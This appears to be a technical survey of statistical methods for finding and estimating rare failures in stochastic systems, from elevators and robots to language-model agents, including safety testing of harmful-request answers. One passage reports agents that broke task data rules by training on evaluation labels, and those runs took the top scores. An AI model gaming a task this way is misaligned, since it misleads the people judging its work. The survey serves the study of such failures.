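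The third algorithm also uses knowledge of the environment. It looks for stable moments that occur in all the repeated runs, such as when every elevator has stopped with its doors open, and starts from the last one before the failure. If that doesn't reproduce the failure, it starts from the one before that.

### Results on elevators, a mobile robot and a robot arm

The three systems tested had different sources of randomness. The elevator system, from the manufacturer Orona, had a deterministic simulator, but the program that assigns elevators to passengers used a random search. Each test was a full day of traffic with between 3,105 and 6,558 passengers. The mobile robot, a Leo Rover, followed copies of three Formula 1 circuits in a simulator that can give different results when the same test is repeated. The third system was a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action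 model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. GR00T generates its actions from random noise, so the policy's own actions can vary between runs.

The optimised algorithm was usually faster than the baseline. Its median time was lower in all six elevator scenarios and on all three circuits, but the difference was statistically significant in only two scenarios and on one circuit. It was also significantly faster on the three longest robot-arm tasks, and it produced significantly shorter inputs in three elevator scenarios and on two circuits.

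Using knowledge of the environment helped less consistently. It shortened the input significantly in one elevator scenario, but took about 43 minutes longer on average in another. It saved time on one robot-arm task and made no significant difference for the mobile robot, which rarely reaches the same stable state in every run.

The table gives the range of averages for the third algorithm with 30 runs per validation. The reduction is in the time to reach the failure.

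| System | Debugging time | Reduction | Runs of the shortened input that reproduced the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators, six scenarios | 1.7 to 3.6 hours | 83 to 96% | 95 to 100% |
| Mobile robot, three circuits | 3.3 to 6.8 hours | 60 to 84% | 93 to 100% |
| Robot arm, three long tasks | 5 to 10 minutes | 93% | 75 to 99% |

The reduction for the robot arm was the same on every task because the algorithm always reached the shortest length it was allowed to try, about 50 of the original 720 actions. For the mobile robot, however, ten reductions of the same failure with the same algorithm ended at ten different lengths.

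The researchers also tried 10, 20 and 40 runs per validation. They dropped a trial of 50 runs because a single reduction could take more than 24 hours. Using 40 runs took the longest on average in every case, without consistently better results. For the elevators, 20 runs gave a good balance between time and reduction. For the robot arm, 10 runs were about as good as 30, because no shortened version failed a full validation.

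On the mobile robot's second circuit, however, ten runs were too few. The shortened inputs reproduced the failure only 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 100 per cent when the algorithm used 30. With 40 runs, they reproduced it 95.5 per cent of the time but were only 33 per cent shorter than the original, compared with 78 per cent for 30 runs. The reduction may have been smaller because the Mann–Whitney test detects smaller differences with more data, so the algorithm rejects more of the shortened versions. The third circuit doesn't fit this explanation, since 40 runs gave the greatest average reduction there.

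### Why shorter inputs fail more reliably

The shortened inputs reproduced the target failure more often than the originals. The researchers suggest that a long run has many points where random events can prevent the failure, and that shortening the run removes most of these points. Their acceptance rule probably contributes too, since it rejects versions that fail much less often than the original and keeps those that fail more often.

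Suppose a robot enters a bend at a bad angle in 40 per cent of runs and then leaves the track in 90 per cent of those. If it never leaves the track otherwise, the original input fails 36 per cent of the time. An input that starts the robot at the bend, already at the bad angle, fails 90 per cent of the time. The second input is much more convenient for a developer, but its failure rate is the probability of failure given the bad angle, so it overstates how often the policy fails on the original route.

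Shortening can also remove the decision that caused the failure. In the earlier example of the fork, an input that starts with the robot already sliding off the bridge reproduces the fall every time. But no policy could prevent the fall from that point, and the test no longer includes the choice of the bridge. Before using a shortened input to look for a fault, a developer can run a second policy from the input's starting point. If that policy often succeeds, the failure is still avoidable from there. If it always fails, the wrong decision may be in the part the algorithm removed, and the developer should try an earlier starting point.

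## Can the search choose the random events as well as the test inputs?

If a simulator lets the tester control its random draws, a search can look for the draws that make the policy fail, instead of fixing them or leaving them to chance. In Lunar Lander, the search would choose the engine noise at every step as well as the starting push.

A search that can choose any random event will find many failures that hardly matter. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the policy's lane at the last moment. No policy could avoid this crash, but it is very unlikely. They therefore search for the most likely sequence of random events that ends in failure.

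### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the adversary, against the policy. The adversary controls the random events, which Lee and colleagues call disturbances. These can be gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Each run works as follows:

1. At step t, the adversary chooses a disturbance uₜ.
2. The simulator applies it, the policy acts, and the state changes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.
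3. The adversary receives a reward of ln p(uₜ | sₜ), where p(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or probability density) of that disturbance in normal operation. The less likely the disturbance, the lower the reward.
4. If the run ends in failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to how far the run was from failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft.
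5. The learning algorithm uses the total reward to improve the adversary's choices, and a new run begins.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose a lander crashes after one gust of four standard deviations or after ten gusts of one standard deviation each. If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of z standard deviations lowers the adversary's score by z²/2 points compared with calm air. The single gust lowers the score by 8 points and the ten smaller ones lower it by 5 in total, so the search would return the ten smaller gusts.

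Some simulators hide their internal state and don't let the tester set disturbances directly. For these, the adversary chooses a new seed at each step, and the simulator draws the disturbance from that seed and reports its probability. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated draws, so the search can't improve a seed by changing it slightly. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the seed sequences it has tried, replays the promising ones from the start and then continues them with new seeds. Replaying works only if the same seeds always lead to the same state, which is not the case in CARLA.

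The researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A run failed if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. In 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs each, the search found a near collision in 18. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, it found one in 25. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

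The researchers considered some of the failures extremely unlikely in practice because the pilots flew so aggressively. The more useful failures included several three-aircraft encounters in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three followed the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

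The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel with the same seeds, and rewarded the adversary when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, all from ten of the encounters. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 encounters. These failures resemble the seed-bugs of Eniser and colleagues, although the same seed can produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge.

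### A likely failure and the probability of failure

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the first two, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure, because the adversary changes how often dangerous events happen.

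The share of encounters in which a search finds a failure can be much higher than the probability of failure, as the ACAS X results show. The search found a sequence of events leading to a near collision in 18 per cent of two-aircraft encounters based on an air-traffic model. A later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017 per cent in almost six million simulated encounters from a data set based on the same model, where events followed the model instead of being chosen by the search.

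The failure probability p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing runs, so the probability of the most likely one can be much lower. Suppose one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁶, and another can happen in a million ways, each with probability 10⁻⁹. The second kind accounts for 99.9 per cent of crashes, but a search for the most likely failing run would report the first.

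A search that finds no failure does not show that the probability of failure is zero. Lee and colleagues note that when their search returns no near collision, there may be none, or the search may have missed one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The tester draws the random events ω from a new distribution Q instead of the true one, and gives each run a weight:

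w(ω) = Pr(ω) / Q(ω).

The estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(ωᵢ) · f(x, ωᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If Q makes an event 40 times as common as it really is, each failure involving that event counts as one-fortieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every failure that could really happen.

Suppose a lander meets a strong gust from the left in 1 per cent of runs and from the right in another 1 per cent. It crashes in 5 per cent of the runs with a gust from either side and never crashes in calm air, so p = 0.001. The table compares two ways of choosing Q.

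| Weather | True chance | Balanced Q | Weight | Lopsided Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gust from the left | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 80% | 0.0125 |
| Gust from the right | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Calm | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 19.99% | 4.9 |

With the balanced Q, 4 per cent of runs crash and each crash counts as 0.025, so the estimated crash probability is 0.001. Reaching a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 2,400 runs, compared with about 100,000 with plain sampling.

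A tester who thinks that only gusts from the left are dangerous might choose the lopsided Q. About 4 per cent of runs still crash, nearly always because of a gust from the left, and each of these crashes counts as 0.0125 of a crash. After 2,400 runs, the tester will usually report a failure probability of about 0.0005, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.0001 either way. The true value is twice the estimate and lies outside the margin.

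The lopsided estimate is still right on average, but only because of rare, huge overestimates. The 2,400 runs have a 1.2 per cent chance of including a crash caused by a gust from the right. Such a crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.042, which is 42 times the true value. If Q never produced gusts from the right, the estimate would settle at 0.0005 however many runs the tester did.

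A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, would not reveal the problem. It is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

and it falls when a few runs have much larger weights than the rest. In the lopsided example, all the observed crashes usually have the same weight, so the effective number of crashes equals the actual number. The diagnostic uses only the runs that occurred, so it can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared.

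*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this kind of error in an experiment. A controller had to keep a pendulum upright while random forces pushed it, and it failed about twice in 100,000 runs, when the pendulum fell to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts Q to resemble the most dangerous runs so far, learned to push in only one direction. In ten trials of 50,000 runs each, its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average, with a spread of only about 5 percentage points, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error.

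Plain sampling with the same budget was also inaccurate, but the inaccuracy was easy to see because 50,000 runs contain only about one failure on average and the estimates varied widely. The researchers' method chooses each disturbance according to the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. Its estimates were 4 per cent too low on average, with a spread of 6 points.

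One precaution against a poor Q is to draw some of the runs from the true distribution. If these make up 10 per cent of the total, no weight can exceed 10. In the lopsided example, this prevents the huge overestimates, but there would still be an 88 per cent chance that 2,400 runs include no crash caused by a gust from the right.

Weights vary more in longer runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose each step's disturbance follows a normal distribution and Q shifts its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The weights typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 either way over 20 steps and about 24 over 1,000 steps, where a few runs can dominate the estimate.

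### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951, estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose 10 per cent of lander runs tilt beyond 20 degrees, 10 per cent of those go on to tilt beyond 40 degrees, and 10 per cent of those crash. If every crash passes through both levels, then

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The tester first runs the policy normally and keeps the runs that tilt beyond 20 degrees. The program copies these runs from the moment they reach that level and continues each copy with new random draws. It does the same at 40 degrees, then multiplies together the share of runs that reached the next level at each of the three stages. With 2,700 runs at each stage, or 8,100 in total, the relative standard error would be about 10 per cent if the runs were independent. In practice it is larger, because copies of the same run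 share a history.

In the adaptive version, the program sets each level from the scores observed so far, so the tester doesn't have to choose the levels in advance. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) uses this version for rare events in statistical models.

The method needs a score that rises as a run approaches failure, and a poor score can make it miss failures. If the lander can also crash upright by descending too fast, a search that keeps only the most tilted runs will discard those crashes at the first stage. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines successive levels with importance sampling to cover several kinds of failure at once.

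### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Splitting and the cross-entropy method get little information from a pass/fail verdict. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided this problem by learning from earlier versions of the policy. Their finished humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a predictor. Earlier versions had failed much more often, so the researchers trained a neural network on records from training to predict the failure probability from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

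The method chooses the test inputs and leaves the other random events to chance. It draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this with a new set until the policy fails.

To estimate the overall failure rate, it uses importance sampling on the starting conditions. The variance of the estimate depends on

Σ Pr(x)² p(x) / Q(x),

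which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to Pr(x)·√p(x). The square root means that an input with a failure probability of 25 per cent gets five times the boost of one with a probability of 1 per cent, not 25 times. The predictor's output stands in for the unknown p(x).

Uesato and colleagues tested a car on simulated race tracks and a humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the median expected number of runs needed to find a failure for five policies. It also gives the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

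| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | With the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate | With the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, but the saving in estimating the failure rate was only 14-fold and 34-fold. Finding a failure requires the predictor to identify only one way the policy fails, while estimating the rate efficiently requires it not to badly underrate any important kind of failure. The time saved in finding a failure was also smaller once the researchers included the time to train the predictor, at 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid.

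The approach assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in related ways. If the final policy has a new weakness, the old records may not reveal it. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) partly addresses this by training a predictor on a substitute agent, then updating it with results from the policy under test.

### Recent work on the distribution of failures

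*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, covers both searching for failures and estimating their probability within a common framework. Researchers have recently applied these methods to more realistic systems and tried to cover several kinds of failure.

Adaptive stress testing remains in use, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied it to the software that plans a commercial self-driving truck's movements in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the test, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing, after training,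 caused a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs.

Nearly all of these collisions followed a similar pattern of errors, so the high success rate does not mean that the adversary found many kinds of failure. When the researchers raised the adversary's penalty for ending a run without a collision from 500 to 10,000, collisions rose from 45 to 96 per cent of training runs, but the adversary used less likely errors.

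They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which aims to draw from the failure distribution:

Pr(ω | failure) = Pr(ω) · f(x, ω) / p(x).

This distribution includes only failing runs, in proportion to how likely each is. The method trains a generative model on random sequences of sensor errors, samples new ones, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the truck closest to a collision, and retrains the model on those. In 300 final runs, it produced nine collisions. They were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and involved sensor errors that were more likely to occur, but each took about 20 times as much computation to find. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

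Both methods chose the errors, so neither 95 per cent nor nine in 300 is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. Even a perfect sample from the failure distribution would show only each kind of failure's share of all failures, and the tester would still need p(x) to know how often any of them happens. Which failures count as likely also depends on the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues used the largest errors that a safety requirement would allow, rather than measurements from a real sensor.

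Methods that do estimate p(x) can still miss a kind of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) studies an example with three separate failure regions. As failures become rarer, a search can easily overlook the third region and give a biased estimate. The paper's method samples from distributions with heavier tails, which makes distant regions easier to reach.

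Importance sampling can also change the policy's own random choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model produces a rare kind of output from a fixed prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces such outputs more often, sample from the copy, and weight each result by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. During training, they monitor the effective sample size and keep the copy closer to the original when the weights become unstable.

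They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of output whose probabilities they had estimated independently. In the setting where these reference values were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, counting the training of the copy. But the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the smaller of two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for outputs rarer than 10⁻⁷. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a change to the model has halved a risk.

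## Do the same problems arise with language-model agents?

The same problems arise with language-model agents. A language model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Testers can make it deterministic by always taking the most likely token, but this hides some failures and exaggerates others. As in some simulators, results can vary even when the program draws no random numbers. A new problem is that the oracle is often another language model, which may give different verdicts on the same answer.

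### Greedy and sampled decoding

At each step, the network gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If ℓₐ is the logit of token a, its probability is

π(a | s) = exp(ℓₐ / T) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. In sampled decoding, the program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In greedy decoding, which users select by setting the temperature to 0, it always takes the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding is therefore the most-likely-action policy π̂, and sampling is stochastic execution.

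Every temperature gives a slightly different policy. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at T = 1, the second has a probability of 25 per cent at T = 2 and 1.2 per cent at T = 0.5. A failure probability measured at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

A language-model agent combines a model with a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to tools such as a file editor and adds the results to the text the model reads. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how agents' scores vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. Automated tests check each fix. The researchers paired each of three models with each of two harnesses and ran every task ten times at each of two temperatures, 60,000 runs in total.

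In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4 per cent with greedy decoding. Devstral-2 solved about 64 per cent with or without sampling, though its sampled runs used a temperature of only 0.2.

### Why greedy output still varies

A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch. The batch size affects how the graphics processor splits up long sums, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a rounding difference can change which one ranks highest, and every later token is then predicted from different text.

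Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a model's answers to the same prompt can vary mainly because the prompt is processed in a batch with other users' requests, not because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, as is often assumed. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control which other requests share their batch. The lab asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

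When the researchers replaced the calculation routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, while the standard software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, now has a similar option.

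Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often the top token changes when a small Qwen model is run on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. It changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 per cent, and at each of those steps the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Even a low rate per token affects many long answers. If changes were independent and occurred at 0.2 per cent of steps, a 500-token answer would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

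The number format makes a large difference. In another comparison on the same model, the top token changed 320 times with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 times with the more precise float16, and never with 32-bit numbers. Text length matters too. With bfloat16 and 512-token texts, batching had no effect, but with 384-token texts and batches of 8 or 16, it slightly changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half the steps. A tester who checked only one length could wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

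These differences can also change whether a run succeeds or fails. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points with bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. The model's answers to the same problem typically varied in length by about 9,200 tokens.

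Setting a seed doesn't prevent these differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Sending requests one at a time may not prevent them either. Servers often save and reuse the calculations for the start of a prompt, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes how this can change the output even when the server is handling no other requests. A tester who uses a hosted model therefore faces much the same problem as one who uses CARLA, and should save the full text of every run because the run may be impossible to replay.

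### Testing safety with one answer or many

A model that gives a safe greedy answer may still give unsafe ones when it samples. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) showed this in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* for unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One of their models had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some sampled answers were still correct. For 38 per cent of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10 per cent. The observed leak rates were below these limits but above zero.

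Scholten and colleagues used the exact binomial limit for these yes-or-no verdicts. For answers that may leak only part of the information, they score each one from 0 to 1. With confidence 1 − α, the probability that the next answer scores above x is at most

(share of n sampled answers that scored above x) + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

With 1,024 answers and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit is never lower than 3.8 per cent. It is this high because the formula holds for every x at once. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the exact method gives a limit of 0.3 per cent after 1,024 clean answers.

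The researchers also sampled 1,024 answers from each of three small models in response to harmful requests and scored them with a classifier. For all three models, the sampled answers were more harmful on average than the greedy ones. In a test with invented author profiles, however, two unlearning methods leaked as much on average with sampling as with greedy decoding, though the greedy test did not show how much the answers varied.

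Sampling does not always make a model look worse. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, 1.0, where it made up 3.0 per cent of answers. Larsen suggests that this may be because the answers were less coherent, rather than because the models were safer.

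The labels were much less stable at high temperatures. At temperature 1, between 13 and 24 per cent of requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. With greedy decoding, 5 to 12 per cent still did. Some of these changes came from the judge. One of the Qwen models gave exactly the same greedy answer five times for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For a Llama model, this happened with only one of 643 requests. A tester can measure this noise by having the judge label the same answers twice.

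Larsen also found that a single answer from the Llama model matched the majority label of the five answers in 98.7 per cent of cases with greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high as measures of reliability, because the single answer counts towards the majority. A majority label also hides rare failures, as the "most runs failed" rule does.

### Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

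Researchers who run an agent several times on each task often use two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k = qᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but it succeeds in all eight (pass^8) only 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of the time. Pass@k is useful when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. When every attempt has consequences, as in handling customers' refunds, pass^k is more relevant.

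The share of inputs that fail is 1 − pass^k under the verdict rule "any run failed" and 1 − pass@k under "every run failed".

To estimate the measures from m runs with c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues count how many groups of k runs would have qualified:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

They then average over tasks. Putting the observed success rate c/m into the simpler formulas would, on average, overestimate pass^k and underestimate pass@k. With nine successes in ten runs, for example, the estimate of pass^8 is 20 per cent, whereas the simpler formula gives 43 per cent. The estimate for a single task is very rough, since ten successes in ten runs would give 100 per cent, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

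DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks per attempt in its better harness. It solved 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5 per cent in all five (pass^5). If every task had had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88 per cent and pass^5 about 0.5 per cent. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and hardly ever solved others.

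A newer model shows a similar gap. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three attempts at each task. In one group of 32 tasks, it solved 18 at least once but only 7 in all three attempts. In another group of 34, it solved 11 at least once and only 1 every time.

### How much agents' scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent on the benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Greedy decoding did not reduce the variation. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Longer tasks give runs more opportunities to diverge, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the most variation in complex workflows involving several applications.

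*WatchPoint* (2026) contains an accidental repeat test of this kind. It compared an agent working alone with one that got feedback from a simulated user. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results in both conditions. But at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) passed on the first attempt in one condition and failed in the other.

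The total score can stay almost the same even if individual verdicts change. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent tried 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so only 35 could add to the variation. If task i has success probability qᵢ and each of N tasks gets n runs, the variance of the overall score is

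Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (N²n).

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the variation. The standard deviation here was about 1.0 percentage point, but it would have been 1.75 if every run had had the same chance of success. It measures variation on a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't show how the agent would do on others.

Variation can be much larger elsewhere. *AgentSWE* (2026) retested unchanged agents and found standard deviations ranging from 4.5 points on one benchmark to 20.8 on another. These figures are uncertain because each is based on only four or five measurements.

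*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the probability that the program ranked a late flight above an on-time one. The study paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0107, was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages, 0.0095. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

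In ten of the same 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on labelled flights meant only for evaluation. These ten runs included the seven highest scores, and averages would hide the violations. At that rate, a tester who did only ten runs would have a 72 per cent chance of seeing no violation, and one who looked only at the scores might take a violation for the best result.

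Researchers recommend different numbers of repeats for different purposes. The first row of the table comes from *DeltaSelect* (2026). The next two come from calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report them.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Entering the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard | at least 5 per task |
| Detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified | about 9 per task |
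| Detecting a 1-point improvement | about 36 per task |
| Ranking agents on the flight-delay task | about 39 to 113 per agent |
| Finding the usual label for a harmful request (Larsen) | 1 with greedy decoding, 3 at low temperature, more at high temperature |

None of these numbers is meant for finding rare failures. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45 per cent.

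*AgentLens* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in verdicts came from the other 16. A tester could add runs to those 16 to get a more precise total, but finding rare failures also requires repeating the 15 that always passed.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A widely used model may answer far more prompts in a day than its developers could test. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from a small test. They predict how probable an output will be for the worst of many prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate its probability for one fixed prompt.

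They start with each prompt's failure probability p(x), which they call its elicitation probability. If the tester is interested in one specific output, no sampling is necessary, because multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives p(x) directly. The method then works as follows:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1.
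2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one work out the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many common distributions, including the normal distribution, the upper tail approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution, in which ln S falls in a straight line. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

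−ln p = c · n^(1/a),

where c is a constant, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

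Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

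The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore better suited to warning that a failure will probably appear than to setting a precise limit on its rate.

Most of these tests predicted the probability of one exact output, although a model can express the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers let p(x) be the probability of any answer containing a key term, and estimated it by sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice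 questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. However, a model's choices in such questions may not match how it acts in a real task.

The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, which may not be true if users change their requests in response to the model's answers. The ten highest scores must also lie far enough into the tail for the straight line to apply. If a rare type of prompt is especially dangerous and none appears in the test, the line will not predict the failures it causes. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, much less than the increase in scale from a typical test to real use.

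### Does the same error recur in altered tasks?

An agent may fail a task because it has a general weakness or because something about the task is unusual. Repeating the task shows how often the agent fails it but can't distinguish these explanations. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an automated testing system, distinguishes them by changing the task. It proposes a cause for the failure and builds "sibling" tasks that preserve the condition thought to trigger it. For example, if an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report, one sibling might ask for a database query whose result the agent also has to save. The same agent then tries the siblings, and a language model judges whether it makes the same error.

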